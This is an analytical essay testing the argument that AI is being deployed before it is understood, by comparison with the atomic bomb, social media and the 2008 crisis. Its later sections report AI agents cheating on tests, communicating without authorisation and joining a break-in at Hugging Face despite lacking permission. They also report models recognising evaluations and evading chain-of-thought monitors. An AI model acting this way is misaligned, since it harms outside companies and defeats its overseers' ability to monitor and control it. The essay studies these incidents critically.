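# AI compared with nuclear weapons, social media and the 2008 financial crisis: technologies deployed before they were understood

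## What is the argument, and what would it mean to understand a technology first?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies sell models that write text and software, hold conversations and carry out tasks on a computer, but the companies' engineers can only partly explain how the models work. People who want more caution often compare this with three earlier technologies. In 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities within a month of the first test explosion. From the mid-2000s a handful of companies brought social media to billions of people. In the years before 2008 banks sold securities whose payments came from pools of home loans, and losses on those securities helped set off a worldwide financial crisis. Those who draw the comparison say that each time, people put a powerful technology to use before anyone understood what it would do.

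Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Governments and companies deployed several powerful technologies before anyone understood them. (Deployment means putting a technology to use outside the setting in which its makers built and tested it. For AI it includes heavy use inside the company that made the model.)
2. Serious harm followed, in large part because of the missing understanding.
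3. AI is like those technologies in the relevant respect, since companies are deploying it before anyone understands it.
4. So further deployment of AI is likely to bring serious harm.
5. So companies should understand AI better before they deploy it further.

Shorter versions of the argument usually leave out the "because" in step 2, but it matters. A technology can also do harm because someone meant it to, or because its owners profited from the harm, and in those cases better understanding might not have prevented it. The move from step 4 to step 5 rests on three assumptions that no historical case can establish: that the understanding is within reach, that the losses from waiting for it would be smaller than the harm it prevents, and that companies that wait would not be displaced by others that don't.

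### How a comparison supports a conclusion

Steps 1 to 4 form an argument from analogy, which carries a lesson from a source case (here the bomb, social media or mortgage securities) over to a target (AI). In the form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature or a similar one. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and nobody has found an acceptable general rule for separating good analogical arguments from bad ones.

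Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out in 1964 that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Yet it would be absurd to infer that congruent lines gather in groups because swans of one colour do. *Structure-Mapping*, by the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983), offers an account of which similarities do count. One of its examples compares a battery with a reservoir. Each stores energy and releases it to power something else, and the comparison rests on that relation, so it doesn't matter whether they have the same shape. Relations that are connected to one another also count for more than isolated ones. When people liken the atom to the solar system, they carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than the planets, because mass, attraction and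 orbit belong to one system of causes. They leave out the fact that the sun is hotter. By this standard, it hardly matters that a chatbot is a different kind of thing from a bomb or a loan. The comparison should carry over a chain of causes in which ignorance shaped how people deployed a technology and the deployment then did harm.

A close structural match can still mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which lend some support to the idea of life on Mars. Today's frozen Mars resembles Antarctica more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, yet ancient Mars was more likely to support life, because cold hinders life. Similarly, AI may share with an earlier technology a feature that limited the harm that technology did, and this similarity would weaken the warning.

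Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, had put causes at the centre in 1966. She asked for observable similarities between the two cases, for a causal link within the source case between the shared features and the feature that the argument projects onto the target, and for no known difference in the essential properties or causes. Physicists, for example, had modelled the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid. For Hesse that analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that nature does not conserve heat as it conserves a fluid. Her conditions seem too strict, though. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, knew of no cause connecting them with the attraction of electricity to metal points, and still reasonably predicted that pointed rods would attract lightning. (His next step was to call for an experiment.)

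*By Parallel Reasoning* (Bartha, 2009) proposes a looser test, which Bartha's encyclopedia entry sets out as two conditions. The source case must have a clear connection between the shared features and the further feature, and there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target. For each of the three historical cases, we therefore have to ask whether a lack of understanding produced the harm and whether it could produce harm in a similar way with AI. A disanalogy, a difference between source and target that weakens the lesson, is serious when it breaks that connection. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI policy and collects the usual objections, including that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device while AI has uses across the whole economy. That difference could undermine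 a plan to copy nuclear controls without weakening a warning about haste. Hatz argues that even a poor match can supply useful concepts and cautionary lessons.

An argument from analogy can aim to show that something is probable, or only that it deserves investigation. Even a weak analogy with the three cases would be enough to show that harm from premature deployment of AI deserves investigation. But delay has significant drawbacks, so the call for it in step 5 is justified only if the harm is fairly probable, or so large that a modest chance of it would justify waiting.

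An analogy argument is stronger when several source cases support the same conclusion, but how easily a case comes to mind is a poor guide to how well it fits. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino in which people had to argue persuasively about a situation that paralleled a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% of them drew on the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when the surface resemblance was low.

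### Three things that "understood" can mean

Whether the three cases do support the same conclusion depends on the word "understood", which covers at least three kinds of knowledge.

- **Understanding of mechanism** is knowing why a technology works as it does. For an AI model it would include knowing why the model gave one answer and not another.
- **Understanding of direct effects** is knowing what a technology does to the people and things it touches, for instance whether regular conversation with a chatbot leaves people more or less lonely.
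- **Understanding of system effects** is knowing what happens when many instances are in use and affect one another, as when thousands of AI programs trade in the same market.

Old household refrigerators show how people can have some of this knowledge without the rest. The coolant was often a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), a type of artificial gas. Engineers knew how the gas carried heat out of the cabinet, and that it was nearly inert under ordinary conditions and, by the usual measures, less hazardous than the chemicals it replaced. For decades nobody knew what the gas from all the world's refrigerators and spray cans would do once it collected in the upper atmosphere. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001), the closing chapter of a volume of case studies on hazards that regulators acted on too late, notes that nobody had recognized even the possibility of an ozone hole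 before 1974, when scientists proposed a mechanism by which such gases could destroy ozone. People understood the mechanism of refrigeration and the gas's direct effects, but missed its effect on the wider system. People can also know a technology's effects without understanding its mechanism, as when doctors have used drugs successfully long before anyone could explain how they worked.

"Understand it first" requires different work for each sense of "understand". Laboratory research can improve understanding of mechanism before release; for AI, research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings is called interpretability. A trial with a limited number of people can reveal many direct effects but tends to miss slow ones. System effects are much harder to study in advance, because some appear only once a technology is in wide use. The argument also has to use "understood"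 in the same sense throughout. If bankers failed to understand system effects and AI engineers fail to understand mechanism, steps 1 and 3 would each be true in a different sense, and the argument would fail.

### What nobody knew, and what some people knew

Saying a technology "was not understood" also leaves open who failed to understand it. The European Environment Agency separates societal ignorance, where nobody has the relevant knowledge, from institutional ignorance, where someone has it but the decision-makers do not. In some of its case studies, decision-makers were warned but discounted or ignored the warning for short-term economic or political reasons. Concealment belongs with these cases because the knowledge exists but does not affect the decision. The broad division is therefore between what nobody knew and what some people knew but others ignored, discounted or hid.

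In 1974 *Nature* published the chemical mechanism by which CFCs destroy ozone, but regulators neglected it until they had firm evidence of actual damage. A satellite programme set up to monitor the ozone layer had detected severe depletion, but analysts set the readings aside as suspect. In 1985 an experiment designed for another purpose confirmed the depletion. The dangers of asbestos were disregarded for much longer. Clear warnings and calls for studies of deaths among workers date from between 1898 and the 1920s, but no systematic monitoring followed, even though the methods of the time were good enough for it.

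The same product can involve both ignorance of a danger and disregard for evidence. Doctors gave the synthetic hormone diethylstilboestrol (DES) to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Decades later, a rare cancer unexpectedly appeared in some of the daughters. But trials in 1953 had already shown that the drug did not work in certain groups of mothers, and marketing continued. If doctors and regulators had acted on those results, they would have spared some of the daughters from a danger that nobody yet knew about.

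The two failures need different remedies. When nobody knows the risks, the remedy is research, along with technological choices varied and flexible enough to withstand surprises. When the knowledge exists but hasn't reached decision-makers, the remedy is disclosure and better communication. When decision-makers know the risks but ignore them, another study will probably change little, and they need a reason to act. The European Environment Agency points to taxes and legal liability that make producers pay for damage. Because the prices of asbestos and CFCs left out the costs to health and the environment, these products had an unfair advantage that kept better substitutes off the market.

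Some cases need both remedies, because nobody knew the answer or had tried to find it. British officials identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy ("mad cow disease") in 1986 and reassured the public that there was no evidence of various dangers. One early assurance depended on the disease not passing from cow to calf. Research to check this began only in 1989 and eventually showed that the disease did.

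Research does not always fill the gaps in people's understanding. When Canadian scientists modelled how several species of fish interact, the species became less predictable as the scientists added more biological data. A rule that forbids deploying a technology until people understand it therefore needs to define how much understanding is enough, or the wait may never end.

### The Collingridge dilemma

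Timing adds a difficulty that neither research money nor good incentives would remove. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Both problems arise because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, the effects of a technology become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build social and economic life around it.

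If that is right, step 5 requires knowledge when it is scarcest, and holding a technology back until people understand it could mean never releasing it. The objection is strong for system effects but much weaker for mechanism and direct effects, some of which people can study beforehand. It has almost no force where somebody knew of the harm early and others disregarded it.

Collingridge thought control was possible, though Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his answers to it. He wanted societies to prefer technologies whose errors are cheap to correct (he called this corrigibility), to keep several technical options open, to design systems that tolerate mistakes, and to manage how a technology becomes entrenched. A system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large units that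 depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure. The most capable AI models are closer to the large units, because a few companies train them in enormous data centres.

These answers suggest a different step 5, under which companies could deploy AI they do not fully understand as long as they or someone else could still withdraw or change it without too much expense or disruption. Someone could accept all the history in steps 1 and 2 and still prefer this rule to "understand it first". A weakness of the rule is that withdrawing a technology may not undo its effects. CFCs already in the atmosphere, for example, stay there for many years whatever regulators decide.

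Genus and Stirling also draw from Collingridge a partial way around the early lack of knowledge. People who lack working knowledge of a new technology may still be able to avoid the biggest mistakes if they know how a class of similar decisions has turned out. The history of earlier technologies would then offer some guidance before AI's effects appear, provided that those earlier decisions belong to the same class.

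## Who compares AI with the bomb, social media and 2008, and what do they want from it?

The three cases did not enter the debate about AI together, and the people who cite them rarely make the full argument from step 1 to step 5. *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, a 2013 post on LessWrong, an online forum whose members often discuss the dangers of AI, asked whether the world could rely on its political and business leaders to handle the arrival of human-level AI without special efforts. Its author worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studied those dangers. The post listed events that might help answer the question, including nuclear weapons and the 2008 financial crisis but not social media. It also listed climate change, recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms), nanotechnology, CFCs,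 asteroids, cyberterrorism, the Spanish flu and large wars.

The author wanted evidence about leaders more than about technologies. The post describes a hopeful argument that the author did not endorse. In that argument, AI would probably show visible signs before it arrived, leaders would respond with safety measures, as they had to the risk from asteroids, and those measures would be enough. Against this, the author named the 2008 crisis, climate change and the Iraq War as problems that leaders had handled badly, and put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signs above 10%. In *Elites and AI*, a follow-up dated 15 June 2013, the author's answer to whether leaders would handle AI well was "probably not". But the list included at least one success, so it could have supported either answer. Most later speakers picked cases that went badly.

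### "First contact" in March 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. By then, Microsoft, Google and other companies were racing to offer AI tools (Fortune, 2023). Ten days after GPT-4 came out, the New York Times published an essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for technology to serve people's interests. In the essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (2023), they called social media "the first contact between A.I. and humanity" and said that humanity had lost.

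The three writers count the software behind social media feeds as a primitive AI. It selects the posts that it predicts will spread furthest and draw the most reactions. This software curated what people had made, whereas language models, the "second contact", create new material. The writers hold that the feeds polarised society, harmed mental health and damaged democracy. They add that everyone now knows about the harm but nobody has repaired it, because too many political and economic institutions have become entangled with the platforms. This is the late stage of the Collingridge dilemma, and they conclude that people should act on AI before daily life depends on it.

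Taken literally, "first contact" makes social media an earlier deployment of AI rather than an analogy for it, so the lesson would not have to carry over from one technology to another. That reading depends on a broad use of the word "AI", and a program that ranks posts can fail in quite different ways from a model that writes them. The essay's stronger link between the two is that companies racing to win the market put both in front of huge numbers of people. The claim is therefore only as strong as the reasons to think that AI companies face the same pressures as social media companies did.

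The essay's immediate aim was delay. Its writers pointed out that drug companies cannot sell a medicine without rigorous safety checks, and they called on world leaders to "buy time", without saying how much. They answered the objection that the West might then lose to China by arguing that uncontrolled deployment could itself make the West lose.

In the same month The Atlantic's *AI Is Like … Nuclear Weapons?* tried several comparisons and found each partial. It began with gain-of-function research, in which virologists make viruses more dangerous in the laboratory, hoping to prevent a pandemic. Like AI, that work offers benefits and risks catastrophe, but the scientists don't get rich from it. Social media is closer in that respect, since companies moved fast for money and regulation lagged. But social media never threatened human survival and gave no country much advantage over its rivals.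 Nuclear weapons match AI better on both counts, but their use is purely military and governments control them. Electricity reaches into almost every part of life, as AI may, but it never threatened to kill everyone. The essay's last comparison is with the physicist Edward Teller's worry in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, since nobody could have undone that or tried again. Further calculations resolved Teller's worry, but the essay holds that no calculation can do the same for AI.

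The essay concludes that AI is like all of these things and so like none of them, which seems too pessimistic. Social media couldn't have killed everyone, but that has no bearing on whether competition makes companies release products too early. The essay does give a good reason not to combine the cases, though. None of its examples had both the commercial race of social media and the stakes of the bomb, so we can't learn from them how the two would interact.

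### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman; IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery; and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of current AI. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, said in his opening remarks that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had an obligation to act on AI before the threats became real (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks, give independent researchers access and pay for harm they cause.

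Senator Dick Durbin said lawmakers had treated online platforms as a new industry that needed breathing space, and Section 230, a 1996 law, had shielded them from liability for what their users posted. He did not want to repeat that mistake. His comparison is that companies deployed social media before there were suitable rules for it, which depends little on whether anyone understood it. At a later hearing, in July, Blumenthal said the mistake had been "to delay and disregard the danger", according to *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office. In his account, people knew of the danger and ignored it. His proposals fit that diagnosis and included licences for companies doing high-risk AI development, third-party audits, a regulatory agency and a bill, written with the Republican senator Josh Hawley, to deny AI companies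 Section 230 protection.

Speakers at the May hearing also brought up the bomb, but they drew other lessons from it. Hawley asked whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and led to greater liberty, or like the atom bomb, whose terrible consequences continue. He said that nobody in the room knew, because the answer depended on what people chose to do. Blumenthal mentioned the atomic era and genetics as precedents in which countries had cooperated. Altman said that international rules for AI might sound impractical, but that governments had managed something similar with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Durbin was less sure that the nuclear example helped, because the US government had been involved in that technology "from day one" and an American agency for AI would have no power over systems from abroad.

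Altman rejected the other comparison, telling Senator Amy Klobuchar, "This is not social media." He argued that a person uses a chatbot alone and can check or change its text, but granted that the text may then spread through social media. Both positions suited a company that favoured licensing and international standards, though they could still be right.

Marcus came closest to making the full argument. He said that even the makers of AI systems "don't entirely understand how they work", that society had acted too slowly on social media, and that many unfortunate decisions had become locked in. He wanted independent scientists to examine new systems before wide release, in something like a clinical trial.

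### Harari on the bomb and on finance

Harari has used all three comparisons, for different purposes. In November 2023, a week after governments met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss AI safety, he told The Guardian that AI differs from nuclear weapons, which had one big danger that everyone understood. In his view, AI presents a very large number of dangerous scenarios, each fairly improbable, that together threaten the survival of civilisation. Accepting this contrast makes it harder to count the bomb among technologies deployed before they were understood, at least as regards its main danger.

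The example that Harari gave of a technology people failed to understand was the collateralised debt obligation (CDO), a security whose payments come from a pool of debts and go to ranked classes of investor. He blamed the 2007–08 crisis on instruments such as CDOs, which few people understood and which regulators therefore failed to control. AI could invent financial devices far more complex than these, he said, and when a crisis came nobody would know what was happening. He thought such a crisis would be catastrophic but would not by itself end civilisation. In his account ignorance led to weak regulation and weak regulation to harm, which is the kind of causal chain that step 2 requires. (Senator Elizabeth Warren's warning about debt in the AI industry uses 2008 differently, since it concerns how companies pay for AI.)

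On 7 May 2024 Harari raised the same fear in Basel, as the guest at the closing session of a summit held by the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. The programme published by BIS (2024) describes the participants as central bankers, regulators, technology leaders and academics. According to The Sociable's *AI in the financial system could spell 'the end of democracy'* (2024), Harari guessed that perhaps one percent of people understand how finance works and asked what would happen if AI reduced that to zero. He said voters could then no longer hold anyone accountable for economic decisions, and that this would be the end of democracy.

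This is a different reason for wanting understanding, because a financial system that ran smoothly could still be objectionable if no human could explain or judge it. But if, by his own figure, 99% of people already don't understand finance, then democracies have been managing with experts whom the public trusts, and the new danger would be that the experts stop understanding it too.

### The comparisons in 2026

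By 2026 some writers were contrasting the three cases. In April the business author Greg Satell (2026) counted nuclear weapons as a success in *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Governed*. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, scientists who had worked on the bomb warned the public about it. A manifesto that the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued in 1955 led to the Pugwash conferences, which contributed to the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Satell also cites the biologists who called in the 1970s for a moratorium on the riskiest genetic experiments until people better understood the dangers. Of all the examples in these pieces, that moratorium comes closest to a working example of step 5.

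Satell contrasts the handling of nuclear weapons with the failures of finance and Facebook, and he doesn't blame ignorance for either failure. He says that people ignored warnings about financial engineering, though he doesn't say who gave them, and he cites whistleblower complaints that Facebook's executives knew their platform was radicalising users and chose growth. He proposes building strong public institutions. His nuclear example is weaker than he suggests, because the restraint he admires came only after the bomb had destroyed two cities.

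Martin Wolf, a columnist at the Financial Times, used the comparisons to argue that decisions about AI should not be left to technology companies. In a June column, which The Irish Times also ran as *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, he answered readers who had told him that a non-expert had no right to comment. He wrote that citizens had a right to debate the atomic bomb and have the same right with AI, and that technology companies' leaders lost any claim to decide for everyone after the damage social media did. He called for an "AI disarmament treaty" between the United States and China, though he expected that attempts to regulate AI would probably fail. His defence of the nuclear comparison is weak because it relies on the fact that AI could also do great harm. That is enough to justify a public debate, but a disarmament treaty also requires something that each side can verify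 the other has given up.

In September Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, urged AI companies to slow down together. The columnist Andreas Kluth responded to the ensuing alarm in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, written for Bloomberg Opinion. He starts with a comparison from 1953, when J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the bomb's design, likened the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle. Each could kill the other, but only at the risk of its own life. Kluth connects this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would gain from cooperating but have reason to betray each other because they lack trust. Players who meet repeatedly can reach stability, as the superpowers did through deterrence. Kluth doubts that rivals in AI will, because the technology has changed so much within a few months.

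Kluth prefers an image from the strategist Thomas Schelling, in which two enemies stand in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike one, but either can raise the risk of an accident. He argues that even this image fails once AI models become players themselves, because they may not share the human instinct to avoid catastrophe. He wants the rivals to slow down together and verify each other's compliance, and Washington and Beijing to coordinate regulation. His argument doesn't depend on anyone having misunderstood the bomb, since both superpowers knew what it could do to them and still pursued the arms race.

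### What a comparison does in a policy debate

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and examined how such comparisons influence law and policy in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, a 2023 review from the Institute for Law & AI. Calling AI a strategic asset, like nuclear weapons, draws attention to races between states and to proliferation. Calling it a product suggests product safety law, which may overlook risks that arise while a company is still developing a model. Such framing can have a real but modest effect. In a 2011 study that Maas cites, people who read a description of crime as a "beast" recommended law-and-order measures. Those who read a description of it as a "virus" put more emphasis on measures like those used in public health, but most of them still favored law and order.

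Comparisons also make particular remedies look natural and achievable. Altman named the IAEA, and Marcus proposed something like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Each implied that AI is enough like the older organisation's subject for the same sort of body to work. Maas warns that such comparisons affect which problems policymakers think need global governance and whether they think a new organisation is feasible.

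A familiar precedent also gives an argument authority, most clearly in law. Judges and legislators tend to extend categories they already know, partly to avoid reopening old disputes. A chatbot's maker may keep some protection under Section 230 if a court likens the chatbot to a search engine, but may be liable for the chatbot's text if the court treats it as the company's own content. Wolf's comparison with the bomb uses precedent in a similar way in politics, since few readers would say that citizens should have left nuclear weapons to the physicists.

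Maas thinks a metaphor can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That may be fair for a metaphor meant to start a discussion, but it is too lenient for steps 1 to 4, because they use the comparison to predict serious harm, and a prediction can be wrong.

### Warnings, rules and pauses

The warnings make the most limited use of the comparison. Hawley's question about the printing press and the bomb, the 2013 post and The Atlantic's essay all encourage people to take AI seriously without settling what to do about it.

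Most of the others want rules. The senators proposed liability and audits, Satell proposed institutions, and Wolf proposed a treaty. Someone arguing for rules has to show that governments acted too late in the past, or that they once acted in time and could do so again, but doesn't have to show that nobody understood the technology. That is why the same speakers can cite the bomb as a model and social media as a failure. Defenders of "understand it first" can't count all these people as allies, because someone who thinks that leaders ignored good warnings may see little use in waiting for better science.

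Fewer of these speakers call for a pause or slowdown, and those calls depend more on the lack of knowledge about AI. Kluth wants the rivals to slow down together. Harari backed a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI, and he and his colleagues wanted time to modernise institutions and learn to master AI. Yet he also told The Guardian that nobody can predict all of AI's dangers, so he wanted regulators who could react as dangers appeared. If he is right, six months of study could not supply all the understanding that step 5 seems to require. The pause would need another justification, such as giving regulators time to hire people who know the technology.

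## What is not understood about the AI systems now in use?

Whether six months or six years of study would help depends on what people don't understand about AI. The answer is different for its mechanism, its direct effects and its system effects.

### Learned from data

Programmers write an ordinary program line by line, so when it does something odd, they can usually find the line responsible. Nobody writes the rules that a language model follows. Engineers choose a general design, collect an enormous amount of text and other data, and start a training procedure. The model repeatedly tries to predict the next piece of text, and after each attempt the procedure slightly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, so that its predictions gradually improve. A later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), adjusts the numbers again to favour good answers and completed tasks. The engineers can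 run the resulting model, but training gives them no description of what any of the numbers does.

Dario Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can explain precisely why it chose one word over another, or why it made a mistake. He called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He likened training a model to growing a plant, because the gardener provides water, light and a trellis but doesn't decide where each leaf goes.

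Doctors have often prescribed drugs without knowing why they work, so "unprecedented" is too strong if it means only that people are using something they can't explain. The claim is more plausible for machines, because engineers do not normally have to study a machine after building it, as a biologist studies an organism. But if this lack of understanding is new with AI, it did not exist for nuclear weapons, social media or the finance behind the 2008 crisis, and a comparison with them has to rest on direct effects or system effects.

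Interpretability researchers had already made some progress when Amodei wrote. Their first obstacle was that most units in a language model respond to many unrelated words and ideas, which lets the model represent more concepts than it has units. Researchers found a way to identify combinations of units that each correspond to one recognisable concept, which they call features. Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized commercial model, though Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

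Researchers could also trace some of the steps from one feature to the next. When a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature triggered a "Texas" feature, which led to "Austin". They had traced only a small number of these chains, called circuits, and expected a model to contain millions. In another experiment, one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. Amodei was willing to bet that interpretability would become a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems by 2027. But he worried that extremely capable AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the tools were ready.

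*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool for identifying the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The lens examines the numbers that a model computes while it processes text, as Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*. It measures how slight changes in those numbers would affect the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts.

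Gurnee and colleagues argue that these concepts play a role like that of the "global workspace" in one theory of the human brain. In that theory, a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while most processing is automatic. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache commented on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) after several exchanges with one of its authors, and Anthropic's team revised its report partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model. It cautions that the finding doesn't show whether Anthropic's model, Claude, has subjective experiences.

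The lens could help with safety if it reveals a concept that affects a model's behaviour but never appears in its answer. But if the paper is right, most of the model's processing takes place outside the workspace. Even a complete list of the concepts a model is ready to express would be far from enough to predict how it will act in an untested situation.

### What a test before release can show

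Developers cannot predict a model's behaviour from its workings, so they run evaluations, which test what it can do or tends to do, usually before release. A pass shows that the model has the ability under those conditions. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have passed with better tools or instructions. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives an example from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles meant to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when the organisers ran it inside their neutral software and 99.9% inside software adapted to OpenAI's models.

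Evaluators can also run out of tasks that are hard enough. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates each task by how long it takes a person, then estimates the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with the tasks it had, and the strongest model had already reached that level. In June it said its newest figures were not robust either.

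METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account. They did much worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

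Models that score well on evaluations don't necessarily do good work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's own capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Evaluations can therefore overstate how useful the best models are in an office, even when they underestimate what those models can do.

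All these tests measure ability, which is only part of what people need to know about direct effects. The effects of months of conversation on a chatbot's users, for example, become clear only after people have used it for that long.

A model may also recognise that its tendencies are being tested and behave better than it would with a real user, so a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, has a section on "metagaming", meaning a model's reasoning about how its work will be graded. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that not having observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

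The problem appears to be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's admission in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. In some tests it was also better at evading the programs that monitor its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Mowshowitz thinks it safe to assume that, unless OpenAI changes course, later versions will always know when they are being tested. This goes further than the evidence, since showing more signs of recognition doesn't mean a model will recognise every test. But if a model recognises even some tests, OpenAI may not know which of its good results to trust.

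### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents (running copies of a model that carry out multi-step tasks), each meant to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and around 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

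OpenAI had known for years that models sometimes cheat on their tasks, but the extent of the agents' cooperation was a surprise. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that would produce information for the rest. One agent paused after noting that it had no permission to attack an outside company, then went ahead when another agent posted the word "GO" and a deadline. Other agents refused to take part. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators listed what had surprised her and called the incident a major warning shot.

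The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but they reasoned that the grading program would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this. Impossible tasks also seem to have contributed to the attack. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

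By late May, an OpenAI team had noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff repaired it and testing resumed, but the leaders of that response didn't know the message board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected its own agents to the attack. OpenAI had programs that read agents' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

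The incident therefore involved both kinds of ignorance that the European Environment Agency describes. Nobody seems to have expected cooperation on this scale, but somebody at OpenAI had seen early signs of it, and the people who needed to know didn't find out. Better interpretability research would not have gotten that information to them. OpenAI's remedies for this include clearer rules about when staff must raise an alarm and who can stop a run.

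OpenAI has a partial explanation of the agents' behaviour. During one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and the training reinforced this. OpenAI also believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which it let agents work together. Both explanations are plausible, but removing some of the training data and seeing whether the behaviour changes would test them more firmly. METR has suggested such experiments and says independent researchers would need far more access to investigate thoroughly, according to The Decoder.

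The outside evidence also has limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where marked.

Other chatbots also may not behave the same way, since these agents were running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but companies also use models heavily in their own research, where these agents were working. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents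 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

Another system effect arises when AI helps to build the next AI. METR investigated this at Anthropic and published a heavily redacted study in November. Its central estimate, reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the acceleration. If so, developers have less time to study each model before a stronger one replaces it. Whether the acceleration will continue depends partly on bottlenecks, but outsiders cannot check the analysis of those because Anthropic redacted it.

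### What developers do know

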